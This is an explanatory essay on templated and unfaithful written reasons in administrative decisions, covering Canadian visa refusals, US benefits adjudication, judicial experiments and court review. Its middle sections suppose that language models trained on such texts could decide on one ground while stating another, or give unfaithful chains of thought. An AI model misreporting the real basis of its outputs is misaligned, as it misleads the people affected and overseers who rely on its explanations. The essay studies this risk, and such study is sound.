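# Templated Reasons in Administrative Decisions and Unfaithful Explanations by AI Models Trained on Them

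## Written reasons, faithful explanations and training on text

A statement of reasons explains a government agency's decision to the person affected and to any court or tribunal that reviews it. Agencies write these statements when they refuse a visa, a benefit or a licence, and often assemble them from standard paragraphs. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to write from examples that include legal and official texts. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports that LegalBERT, a model that classifies legal documents, learned from 12 gigabytes of English legal text. If officials sometimes give a reason other than the one they acted on, a model that learns from their texts might learn to do the same.

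In an invented example, a visa officer reads an application for a three-week visit. The applicant's bank balance is fairly low, and her passport comes from a country whose nationals, the officer believes, tend to overstay. He refuses the visa and writes in the letter that she has not shown enough money for the trip. He would still have refused her if she had twice the money, but he would have approved her with the same balance and a different passport.

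Her country is the *real ground* of this decision, the consideration that produced it, so changing it would have changed the outcome. Her low funds are the *stated ground*, the consideration given in the written reasons. A *counterfactual test* can separate the two by changing one feature of a case and checking whether the decision changes as the explanation implies. The letter wrongly implies that more money would have got her a visa and that a passport from another country would have made no difference.

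In real cases, an officer may refuse only when an applicant has both a low balance and a distrusted passport, so a letter that cites only money gives half of the real ground. Or either feature may be enough by itself. Changing only one then leaves the refusal in place, and the test seems to show no ground at all.

A statement of reasons is *legally sufficient* when it can withstand appeal or judicial review, in which a court checks whether an agency acted lawfully. In the United Kingdom, for instance, reasons must be intelligible and adequate, as the barristers' chambers Francis Taylor Building (2023) notes in *Securing ‘Sufficient and Adequate’ Reasons in Disciplinary Proceedings*. The visa letter could well meet this standard, because the balance really was low, the rules require enough money, and a reviewer who sees only the file has nothing to object to.

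An explanation is *faithful* when the reasons it states are the ones that led to the decision, and the letter does not meet that standard. By contrast, an officer who wrote that he refused because of the applicant's country would have given a faithful explanation, but he might lose on review if the law does not allow him to consider nationality.

### What written reasons are for

The legal scholar Peter Cane (2015) defines reasons as the "explanations or justifications" that officials give of why they acted as they did. To explain a decision is to report what brought it about, whereas to justify it is to show that the law and the facts support it. In the visa case, the low balance at least helps to justify the refusal, but it does not explain it.

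In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), its leading judgment on judicial review, the Supreme Court of Canada held that reasons explain how and why an official made a decision, show the parties that the official considered their arguments, and guard against arbitrary use of public power. Canadian law does not require written reasons for every decision, but it tends to require them where the outcome seriously affects an individual or where there is a right of appeal. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Mashaw (2012) quotes, makes the administration's duty to give reasons part of a right to good administration.

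The most obvious use of reasons is to inform the person affected. Ombudsman NT's *Giving Reasons for Decisions*, guidance from the complaints body of Australia's Northern Territory, adds that they help that person decide whether to seek review or appeal. An unfaithful letter defeats both purposes. If the visa applicant believes the letter, she will save for a year, apply again and be refused again. If she appeals instead, she will send in bank statements, and the appeal won't address her country, which was the real reason for the refusal.

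Having to write reasons also disciplines officials. According to the Supreme Court of Canada, drafting reasons pushes decision-makers to examine their own thinking more carefully. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe a similar expectation that writing reasons will make judges deliberate more and keep closer to legal norms. This expectation is sensible if the writing can still change the outcome, but it does little to discipline an officer who has already refused and then picks a paragraph from a menu.

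The text of an official letter can be boilerplate, post hoc or untrue, and it can have any one of these faults without the others, though critics tend to conflate them.

*Boilerplate* is standard wording that an agency reuses across cases with little or no change. An agency may send the sentence "you have not shown that you have enough money for your stay" to a thousand applicants, and a reader learns almost nothing from it about any particular file. The sentence is still a faithful explanation if the officer who pasted it in did refuse the application for lack of money.

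*Post hoc justification* means reasons that someone composes after making a decision, to support it. These reasons can still be accurate, as when an official refuses an application on Monday because of a low balance and records that reason on Friday. They are worrying when an official refuses on instinct and then searches the file for a defensible reason.

Whether a written reason is untruthful depends on what the writer believes. Legal scholars have developed this idea mostly for judges. *A Theory of Judicial Candor* distinguishes a narrow conception of candour, which a judge violates only by writing what he does not believe, from a broad one that also requires him to be open about how hard the question was. *Judicial Sincerity* defends a duty to give sincere public justifications and treats it as weaker than a general duty of candour.

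The visa officer tells the truth when he writes that the balance is low, but he says something he knows is untrue if he adds that this is why he refused when it wasn't. If he has persuaded himself that money was the reason, he is sincere, but his explanation is still unfaithful. Because faithfulness doesn't depend on sincerity, we can ask whether a model's stated reason matches what drove its output without first settling whether the model believes anything.

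Sometimes a decision letter gives no reasons, and the reasons are recorded elsewhere in the file. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Baker v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (1999), the letter refusing an immigration request contained no reasons. Officials handed over a junior officer's notes, which the senior officer had used in deciding, only after the applicant's lawyer asked. The applicant then challenged the decision partly on the ground that the notes gave rise to a reasonable apprehension of bias. If the letter had included a competent paragraph about the immigration rules, her lawyer would have had less cause to ask.

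### Plausible and faithful explanations

Computer scientists found the same gap when they tried to make AI systems explain themselves. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that their field kept confusing plausibility with faithfulness. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

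Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system, similar to the visa office, with two components. One makes decisions, and the other is a text generator that has learned from explanations written by people to explain those decisions. With training, the generator sounds more like its human examples, but nothing in that training need tie its explanations to how the first component decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that such a system offers plausibility with no guarantee of faithfulness. If the examples are refusal letters, the letters themselves may also misreport the decisions of the officials who wrote them.

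Jacovi and Goldberg regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An implausible explanation would have made the judge suspicious. El Kacemi and colleagues make a similar point about legal AI, where an unfaithful explanation can make biased or arbitrary reasoning look principled.

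Human readers also cannot detect unfaithful explanations by reading carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if readers understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that explanations are faithful either. Suppose a system is supposed to highlight the words that mattered to its answer, but it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

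A later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as the explainer's incentive. It notes that persuasion is only one of several purposes of explanation, which also include teaching and assigning blame. An agency that expects an appeal has a strong incentive to give plausible reasons. On this view, legal sufficiency looks like a specialised form of plausibility, in which the agency must convince a reviewer and the law sets out what should convince them.

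Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that the results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg had already proposed replacing a strict yes or no with the question of how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases, because any explanation simplifies and so will misdescribe the process for some inputs. Researchers can test models in a way they can't test officials, by giving a model the same visa file a thousand times with only the passport changed.

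### How a language model learns from text

Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026) describes pre-training, the first stage of training, as learning language by predicting the next word across massive amounts of text. The predicted piece of text may be shorter than a word. For example, if the training text contains a refusal letter and the model has received "you have not shown that you have sufficient", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, say 60% to "funds" and 20% to "ties". The training procedure compares these probabilities with the piece that follows in the letter. It then slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, so that the right piece becomes more probable next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions.

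This procedure favours whatever the official wrote. If his real reason left no trace in the file, it cannot affect the adjustments, but often it does leave one. Where a collection contains the facts of each case as well as the outcome, a model that has to predict outcomes gains from learning any regularity that connects them, including one between passports and refusals. El Kacemi and colleagues describe models trained on historical legal texts as absorbing the institutional and social biases in those texts. The same documents could therefore teach a model how officers decide and, separately, how they write.

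*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of texts. An agency might fine-tune a general model on its past decisions so that the model drafts in the house style. The set can be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples they had generated with stronger models.

In *reinforcement learning* the model produces its own outputs, and the training procedure rewards the desirable ones and penalises the rest. Sometimes the reward reflects human preferences. For mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answer, it can depend on whether the answer is correct. If people score draft refusal letters by how good they look, by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument they are scoring plausibility. If a program checks only whether the model reached the same outcome as the agency,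 the model gets no reward for giving accurate reasons.

Many current models also write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres might first work out that the third side is 13, then add the three lengths and answer 30. This order seems to favour faithfulness because the chain of thought can shape the answer, whereas the refusal letter comes after the decision.

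A model's chain of thought need not show how it reached its answer, as *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues. The paper sets four conditions for a faithful chain. Its steps must matter to the answer, so that reversing a step would make a difference. The answer must depend on the chain and not on some hidden consideration. The chain must disclose every critical cause, though not every internal computation. It should also be logically sound, though the paper softens this condition because a model may reason badly and report that faithfully. In the triangle case, suppose the question includes the false sum "5 + 12 + 13 = 32". A model might copy it, answer 32, and present the sum as its own work. A model would be doing the same thing if it refused a visa because of the applicant's passport but wrote three careful sentences about bank balances.

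There is some reason to think a model could carry such habits beyond the kind of text it learned them from. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the AI company Anthropic sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have, says that training a model in even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person asking. Such a model might generalise to being the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person in front of it. The document presents this as Anthropic's current understanding. Paragraphs that officials have polished to survive an appeal are a strong example of covering oneself, so training on them might have a similar effect.

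The question about models trained on official reasons therefore has two parts. The first is whether such a model copies the form of those reasons, including their stock sentences and references to the rules. Training a model to predict the next word directly encourages this, and the copying does little harm when the stock sentence is true of the case. The second is whether the model also learns to decide on one ground while stating another, for example by refusing an applicant because of her passport but giving her bank balance as the reason.

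## How agencies write reasons, and how these differ from the real grounds

Whether a statement of reasons is faithful depends partly on how an agency produces it. The person who drafts the text may not have made the decision, may start only after the outcome is settled, or may pick the sentences from a list. In each case, the stated ground can differ from the real one even if nobody means to mislead. Canadian visa offices, US Social Security judges and the US Board of Veterans' Appeals each organise the work differently.

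### Canadian visa refusals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the department that decides visa applications, keeps its files in a database called the Global Case Management System. The database loads slowly, especially in offices with poor internet connections, so in March 2018 officers began using Chinook, a tool that IRCC employees had built in Microsoft Excel. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, Chinook uses no artificial intelligence and lets some offices process up to 35 per cent more applications.

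Much of what outsiders know about Chinook came out in one lawsuit. In December 2020, an officer refused a study permit to Abigail Ocran, who wanted to come from Ghana to study business administration in Calgary. When she went to court, the government filed an affidavit from Andie Daponte, an IRCC director who had helped create the tool. *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* (Balakrishnan, 2021) reported on the affidavit and on Daponte's answers under cross-examination.

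Chinook copies details such as age, citizenship, marital status and purpose of visit from many applications into a spreadsheet. Assistants can add summaries of an applicant's finances and travel history, and officers can set alerts that mark files containing certain keywords as high or low risk. The deciding officer then reviews the applications. Daponte said that officers must look at everything and make sure they agree with the assistants' summaries, but Chinook does not track whether officers open the underlying documents. When an officer decides to refuse, a window called the notes generator opens with a multiple-choice list of reasons. The officer selects reasons, and the generator suggests wording to use, adapt or ignore. The reasons then go into the department's database, and IRCC instructs officers to delete the spreadsheet the same day.

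The officer therefore decides first and chooses the wording afterwards, and if he would rather not state his real ground, he can use an acceptable sentence already on the screen. Meurrens, in *Chinook*, quotes a message that IRCC shows officers when they enter the tool, asking them to "write an individual note" if the generated notes do not reflect their reasons. But writing individual notes takes time, and study permit applications from abroad more than tripled between 2011 and 2019. Daponte also testified that no oversight function ensures that managers review an officer's decision process in Chinook.

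*Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), a Federal Court decision, reproduces the letter refusing Ocran's application and the database notes on it, both dated 16 December 2020. In the letter, the officer wrote that he was not satisfied she would leave Canada at the end of her stay and listed four grounds: her travel history, family ties, purpose of visit, and personal assets and financial status. The notes were longer and contained a few facts about her, such as her age and her late completion of secondary school, along with phrases that would fit most students, such as that she was single and mobile and had no dependents.

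The letter and the notes are hard to reconcile on travel history. The officer listed it in the letter as a ground for refusal, but wrote in the notes only that it was "insufficient to count as a significant positive factor". The government argued that the officer had treated it as neutral. The judge disagreed, reasoning that it must have counted against the applicant if the letter listed it, but he upheld the refusal on the other three grounds. A bare list of headings cannot show whether a factor hurt an applicant or merely failed to help her. Neither text shows which the officer meant, or whether travel history affected the outcome.

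In the notes, the officer also called Ocran's uncle in Calgary a "third party" when discussing who would pay for her studies, and a strong family tie when discussing whether she would overstay. Her lawyer called this inconsistent. The judge reasonably read "third party" as meaning only that someone else would be paying. Still, an officer who chose his sentences one at a time could easily describe the same person in both ways.

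In the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), a different officer used Chinook to refuse an Iranian engineer who wanted to study management. The officer ended her notes with almost the same formula as in Ocran's case, about "weighing the factors in this application" and not being satisfied. She wrote that the applicant's ties to Iran were weaker because the applicant's child would travel with her, although her husband would stay behind. She also wrote that the course was not a logical next step, although the applicant had explained at length why it was. The judge found these reasons unjustified and set the refusal aside. We cannot tell from the texts alone why the reasons fit the file poorly. The officer may have skimmed the study plan and sincerely concluded that it made no sense, in which case her explanation was careless but faithful. Or she may have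 had another ground and found this one convenient.

Some influences on a decision may never appear in the letter. The judge in *Mehrara* described a separate system, the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, that scans incoming applications for patterns that algorithms have found in past cases with bad outcomes, such as misrepresentation. A risk assessment officer can investigate a match and pass the results to the officer who decides. IRCC's briefing note *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) explains that the department withholds the specific keywords linked to risk profiles because releasing them could encourage fraud. An applicant whose file carried a warning could thus receive a letter about her finances and be unable to find out whether the warning mattered. However, officers record such indicators in the database. Mehrara's file had none, and her officer testified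 that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were.

The officers' *working notes*, temporary remarks they type into the spreadsheet as they go, might come closer to the real ground than anything else in writing. Officers copy the rest of the spreadsheet into the database but leave these notes out, and the daily deletion destroys them. IRCC gave privacy and the cost of redaction as its reasons. The court in *Mehrara* accepted that working notes are like sticky-note reminders and are not the reasons for a decision, though the judge doubted that deleting everything daily was best practice. Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who regularly requested officers' notes, told Balakrishnan that they used to run to several detailed pages but had become scarce.

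Most refused applicants no longer need an access request or a lawsuit to see the final notes. According to IRCC's *Explaining application refusals* (2025), the department has sent them with most refusals of temporary residence since 29 July 2025, and with most refusals of permanent residence since 26 May 2026. Because it sometimes removes sensitive passages, it advises applicants who go to court to declare that they have not received reasons, even if they have a note, so that the court can request the complete version. Under this policy, Ocran would have seen at once what the officer had written about her travel history. But sending a note earlier does not make it more faithful if the officer assembled it from the generator's suggestions.

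Lawyers report that the notes often contain little. Jacqueline Bonisteel told Global News (2026) that the same "canned lines" appear in almost every refusal, whereas five years earlier even a brief explanation gave some sense that an officer had engaged with the evidence. Another lawyer, Andrew Koltun, won a court case for an Afghan client, but the second officer copied and pasted the first officer's reasons, including the error. The immigration minister's press secretary denied that technology was responsible, saying that AI plays no role in decisions on applications and that trained officers make every refusal after a full human review.

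The lawyers and the department could both be right, because an officer can review a whole file and then paste in a stock paragraph. The lawyers' accounts are a selected sample, since people who accept their refusals seldom hire a lawyer. Court filings don't settle the matter, because although immigration cases in the Federal Court rose from about 6,400 in 2020 to more than 28,000 in 2025, the department was also processing record numbers of applications. The refusal rate for study permits rose from 34 per cent in 2018, the year Chinook arrived, to 40 per cent in 2019. That rise might reflect stricter officers, weaker applications or the tool, but knowing the cause wouldn't establish whether the officers' stated reasons were true.

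### US benefits decisions

In the United States, people denied disability benefits can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge of the Social Security Administration (SSA). The judge decides the case, and a staff writer, often a paralegal or an attorney, then drafts the decision.

SSA's *Decision Writing Instructions*, part of a manual that the agency last updated in October 2026, requires the judge to tell the writer the outcome, the step of the agency's disability test at which the claim succeeds or fails, the claimant's impairments, what work-related activities the claimant can still perform, and how convincing each medical opinion is. The judge must also supply the rationale for every finding that affects the outcome, and may not delegate any finding to the writer. The writer can start from an official template that follows the steps of the test. The judge then proofreads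 the draft.

SSA tries to limit boilerplate. Its *Writing the Decision* bars judges from using "non-prescribed standardized language" in the rationale, so any stock wording there should be the agency's own. This is stricter than having officials pick refusal reasons from a list, because someone has to write out how the claimant's evidence supports the outcome.

The writer, however, relies on the judge's instructions. If the judge disbelieved a claimant because of her manner at the hearing but gave the writer only a rationale about medical records, the writer could follow every instruction and still produce an unfaithful decision. SSA also forbids judges to include personal opinions unrelated to the facts or policy in their instructions. This rule protects claimants from insult and discourages irrelevant thinking, but it also keeps such an opinion out of the decision even if it influenced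 the judge.

The manual also prohibits judges from sending writers instructions without enough rationale, or telling them to listen to an expert's testimony about jobs without specifying the jobs and figures that support the finding. SSA probably made these rules because some judges had left writers to find the support themselves. It also restricts *alternative findings*, in which a judge denies a claim at one step and adds that it would fail at another step too. The second ground protects the decision if a court rejects the first, but the judge may not have relied on it in reaching the decision.

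The wording can even come from outside the agency. SSA's *Use of Language Supplied by Claimants and Representatives*, an older version of the rules, allowed judges to adopt a rationale written by the claimant's side, provided that the claimant won and that the findings came from the judge's own independent judgment. The stated reasons in such a decision might be those of the claimant's lawyer, and they are faithful only if they also persuaded the judge.

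At the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears appeals about veterans' benefits, attorneys appear to draft decisions before judges make them. Woodarek (2023), in a union grievance, wrote that about 1,000 attorneys draft decisions, which judges review and sign. In an earlier grievance, the union, AFGE, called these drafts "tentative decisions". If a judge reads the draft and finds it persuasive, its reasons may be more faithful than those in a visa refusal, because they came before the judge's decision and helped to cause it. If the judge signs without reading, the attorney has in effect decided the case, and the text shows at best why the attorney chose that outcome. At a U.S. House hearing between 2013 and 2015, a speaker alleged that higher production targets had led judges to sign without reading, but the allegation does not establish how often this happened.

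The Board's attorneys also work fast. In October 2017 the Board raised their annual quota from 125 cases to 169, or roughly two every three working days. In May 2018 it introduced an Interactive Decision Template, which changed how attorneys retrieve standard language and data (Zellmer, 2018, *Board of Veterans' Appeals Releases New Template for Decisions*). Two months later the Department of Veterans Affairs announced a record number of decisions for the year and gave the template part of the credit (VA, 2018).

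*VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) describes the Board's quality checks in testimony from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Over three fiscal years, the court that reviews the Board had sent back about 80 per cent of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not adequately explained its findings. An inadequate explanation can still give the real grounds for a decision. The Board's reviewers check a random sample of about 300 drafts a month for poor service to the veteran, breaches of procedure, and clear mistakes of fact or law. These categories do not cover a draft that gives a defensible ground in place of the real one. Curda also found that the Board did not assess whether its judges decided cases consistently. Comparing judges' decisions can expose influences missing from the written reasons.

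### When standard wording is true

Officials who reuse a paragraph may be telling the truth each time. A Canadian officer must refuse a study permit if the applicant lacks the money or has not shown that she will leave Canada, so thousands of refusals are made on the same two grounds. Writing a new sentence for each refusal would add work without making the reasons more accurate. Stock wording can also protect applicants, because lawyers have checked it and officials apply it to everyone.

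Readers cannot tell from a templated paragraph whether it gives the real ground for a decision. If officers send the same paragraph about insufficient funds to 1,000 applicants, and funds were the real ground for 900 of them, the other 100 receive a false reason in the same words.

Writing out the reasons for a decision can also change it. American judges say that an opinion "won't write" when they try to justify a tentative outcome and find that they can't, and they sometimes decide the other way as a result. An SSA judge who has to set out a rationale at every step might likewise find a gap before the writer starts work. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychological experiments on people who had to justify their judgments. People who learned that they would have to do so before they had formed an opinion tended to think more critically,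 especially if they did not know what their audience wanted to hear. Those who found out after committing themselves tended to defend their decision.

Visa officers know in advance that they must give reasons for a refusal, so they might also benefit from the first effect, although choosing from a menu of ready-made sentences weakens it.

### Experiments with judges

Drafting procedures show how stated and real grounds could differ, but not whether they do. A researcher can find out with a counterfactual test that compares the reasons as well as the decisions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016) ran such a test with 32 US federal judges in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*.

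Each judge had 55 minutes to decide an appeal by a man whom an international tribunal had convicted of helping others commit war crimes. The judges received realistic materials, including legal arguments and an earlier decision on the same legal question. Spamann and Klöhn varied two things independently: the precedent, which ought to matter to a judge, and facts that made the defendant more or less sympathetic but had no bearing on the law. Each judge saw only one of the four resulting versions of the case.

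The defendant's personal characteristics strongly affected whether judges upheld the conviction, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Yet the judges discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons, and not these characteristics.

Each judge saw only one version, so the result supports a conclusion only about the group. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of judges uphold the unsympathetic man's conviction and 40 per cent uphold the sympathetic man's. Then the defendant's identity would have changed the decision of at least 40 per cent of judges. If none of them mentions it, many of their explanations must be incomplete, though nobody can tell which judges would have decided differently. The judges may still have been sincere, because a judge who sympathises with a defendant may find his legal arguments stronger and honestly report that they persuaded her.

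The experiment spread 32 judges over four versions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent. The finding about the defendant is firmer, because an effect has to be large to show up in so small a sample. The judges were also deciding an unfamiliar kind of case, with no real defendant and no colleagues to argue with. Judges working in their own field might rely more on precedent.

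In *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, Liu and Li (2019) ran experiments with serving judges in China. They too found that considerations outside the law influenced decisions, and that judges used ordinary legal techniques to justify the results. Finding a similar pattern in such a different legal system makes it less likely that the American result was peculiar to one case or one group of judges.

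Visa officers and benefits adjudicators have less time than judges and use shorter forms. A comparable experiment would vary the passport in a visa file and compare refusal rates with the reasons officers select in the notes generator.

### Disparities between asylum judges

*Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared how US officials decided similar asylum claims, using data that included about 140,000 decisions by immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 per cent. Across the country, female judges granted asylum in about 54 per cent of cases and male judges in about 37 per cent.

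Courts generally assign these cases without regard to their merits, so over many cases each judge should receive a similar mix of strong and weak claims. Gaps this wide therefore mean that many applicants would have had a different outcome with a different judge. No judge would give the assignment as a reason in a written decision.

The judges may still have given true reasons. One judge may demand documents to support an applicant's story, while another accepts consistent testimony. If the first writes that he refused asylum for lack of documents, his reason is true, because he would have granted it had the applicant produced them. He leaves out that his standard is unusually strict. The disparity shows that something beyond the facts of the case affects outcomes, but we can't tell from it whether a judge is strict and reports his standard honestly, or dislikes Colombians and writes about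 documents instead.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that US immigration judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case, an influence no judge would defend as a reason. They found similar patterns among loan officers and baseball umpires. They prefer the explanation that people expect chance to even out quickly, so after a strong claim a judge expects a weaker one and reads the next file accordingly. They could not entirely exclude a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks worse after a good one.

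Judges are probably unaware of this influence, so they could not report it. It is also small on average, and for most applicants the previous case will have made no difference. Spamann and Klöhn compared outcomes with what the judges wrote, but neither asylum study did. The asylum studies therefore provide strong evidence that unstated influences affect real decisions on a large scale, but only indirect evidence about how faithful the written reasons were.

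## What courts check in written reasons and what they miss

An applicant who suspects that an official refused them for a reason other than the stated one can ask a court to review the decision. The judges usually see the statement of reasons and the agency's file but seldom hear from the official. They can ask whether the reasons are adequate, consistent with the file, given at the time of the decision, and sincere. Few decisions reach a court, but agencies write their templates with court review in mind, so the courts' standards also affect the reasons given in decisions that are never reviewed.

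### Adequate reasons

American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave for it. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission, which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let the managers convert these shares into stock of the new company the way other shareholders could. It said it was applying principles courts had already set for people in positions of trust.

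The Supreme Court found that courts had established no such principle. The Commission then offered the better argument that it had learned from long experience of reorganisations how much power managers have over their timing. The Court would not uphold the order on that ground, because the Commission had not relied on it when it decided.

Appeal courts will affirm a lower court's correct judgment even if the judge gave a wrong reason for it. The Supreme Court also regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress did not state, as Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*. Courts are stricter with agencies because Congress has entrusted certain policy choices to them, and a court that supplied its own reason for an agency's decision would be making the choice itself.

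*Chenery* prevents government lawyers from defending a weak letter with a new argument. But judges can apply it without finding out whether the letter gave the real reasons for the decision, so the visa officer's letter about money would pass.

An agency must also address the main issues. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected a road-safety agency's repeal of a rule because the agency had not discussed amending the rule instead. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) describes how American courts now routinely send decisions back because the agency's rationale does not explain some critical fact or issue. Courts will still uphold an unclear explanation if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached its decision.

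The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Vavilov*. The official must actually have justified the outcome, and it is not enough that someone could justify it. Judges should not use their own reasoning to fill a fundamental gap in the official's reasons. Officials must also respond to the person's central arguments.

These rules reward thoroughness, because an agency can lose a case by leaving out a topic but not by including an insincere sentence about it, unless the evidence contradicts that sentence.

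Read literally, European Union law appears to require the real ground for a decision, because a statement of reasons must contain the considerations of fact and law that determined it. But EU courts mostly check whether the statement is good enough to serve two purposes. In *Heylens* (1987), which Mashaw discusses, the Court of Justice held that a national authority must give its reasons to a worker whose freedom of movement it restricts, so that he can decide, knowing the relevant facts, whether to go to court, and so that the court can review the decision if he does. A detailed but false reason gives the judges something to review, so it can look adequate even though it misleads the worker.

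### Reasons that fit the file

Judges can catch boilerplate when they compare it with the evidence. A well-known example is *Christine Bjornson v. Michael Astrue*, a disability case in a US federal appeals court, with an opinion by Posner (2012). Bjornson had had about nine operations on her brain and spine. She testified that she had excruciating headaches four or five days a week and spent most of the day lying down. An employment expert told the Social Security judge that nobody who had to lie down for an hour at irregular times each working day could hold a job. The judge nevertheless found that Bjornson could do sedentary work.

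The judge's decision in Bjornson's case included a paragraph that the Social Security Administration had drafted for its judges to insert. According to this paragraph, Bjornson's statements about her symptoms were not credible to the extent that they were inconsistent with the "above" assessment of her ability to work. The assessment came later in the decision. More seriously, the wording implied that the judge had first determined what work she could do and then used that result to decide whether to believe her.

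Posner wrote that this "gets things backwards", because her ability to work depended on whether her account of the headaches was true. The judge had actually decided first that she was exaggerating and concluded from this that she could work, so the template misdescribed his reasoning. When the court asked the government's lawyer what the passage meant, he admitted that he did not know.

Posner's court had already criticised an earlier version of the template, which called claimants "not entirely credible", because a reader could not tell how much weight the judge had given their testimony. In 2004 another appeals court had complained that the agency was using one paragraph to reject many claimants' testimony, almost regardless of whether it was relevant to the case. Bjornson's decision still used the template, with an extra clause that Posner thought made it worse.

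Posner also found mistakes unrelated to stock wording, which anyone with the file could check. One doctor had written that Bjornson must "sit or lie down" several times a day, and the judge had treated this as a need only to sit. The judge had also suggested that a second doctor might have exaggerated out of sympathy, although that doctor did not know her and a state agency had paid for the single examination.

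The same court limited this criticism in *Alan J. Best v. Nancy A. Berryhill* (2018). Best objected that a Social Security judge had stated what work he could do before discussing his diabetes and mental health. The court replied that legal decisions often put the conclusion before the support for it, and upheld the denial. This judge had also used the stock phrase "not fully credible", but had supported it with doctors' notes and with Best's and his wife's reports of his activities.

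The court was right that the order of paragraphs does not reveal the order in which a judge thought, so a judge who decides on instinct and then finds good evidence to cite can write reasons that pass review. A drafter who wants to keep a stock phrase can learn from the two cases to follow it with details from the file.

### Reasons given at the time

Courts distrust reasons that an agency produces only after someone sues. The leading English authority is the Court of Appeal's *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). Andrei Ermakov had moved from Greece and applied to the council for housing. The council refused in January 1994. It wrote that he was intentionally homeless because he had accommodation in Greece, that it was not satisfied his family had been harassed there, and that he could reasonably have stayed. In June, the council's principal homelessness officer swore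 an affidavit for the court case that gave fundamentally different reasons, and the council admitted that its original explanation was inaccurate.

The Court of Appeal quashed the refusal. An agency may use later evidence to clarify its reasons or, exceptionally, to correct them, for instance where someone left out a word by mistake. The court described the limit as "elucidation not fundamental alteration", and added that judges should very rarely uphold a decision with manifestly flawed reasons because of reasons the agency offers during the case.

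The council lost after telling the court its letter was wrong. If it had defended the letter, the judges would probably have asked only whether the file supported it. The rule is still sensible, because judges cannot easily tell whether a late explanation is true or invented, and an applicant needs to know from the start what he has to answer.

Courts may even exclude evidence that the real ground for a decision was lawful. In *Lanner Parish Council, R (on the application of) v The Cornwall Council*, Jackson (2013) considered a planning committee's approval of 25 houses at the edge of a village. In its reasons, the council stated that the scheme complied with a draft housing policy, but the policy allowed only about 12 houses. A councillor who had spoken at the meeting testified that the members knew this. The first judge believed him and found that the committee had lawfully chosen to depart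 from the policy.

Jackson held that the first judge should have disregarded this testimony. Except in unusual circumstances, a public authority may not contradict its own official record of what it decided and how. The public can therefore rely on the record, but a court may hold an authority to a stated reason that was not its real one.

American law also discourages late explanations. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation approved a highway route without writing down his reasons. The Supreme Court refused to rely on affidavits that he and other officials wrote for the litigation, and allowed the trial court to question the officials instead. Mashaw points out that administrators who would rather not testify about past decisions should write down their reasons at the time.

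Canadian visa officers who used the Chinook tool picked their reasons from a menu after deciding to refuse, but usually before the refusal letter went out, so the reasons counted as contemporaneous. Judges have no record of when the officer actually decided, so they compare the date of the text with the date of the official decision.

### Sincere reasons

Danish law requires an authority's explanation to cover the whole decision and state the grounds for it correctly. Officials may use standard wording if they connect it to the circumstances of the case. The rule therefore forbids the visa officer's letter about money. But an applicant still has to show that the letter is untrue, and often has only the documents that the agency chose to create and keep.

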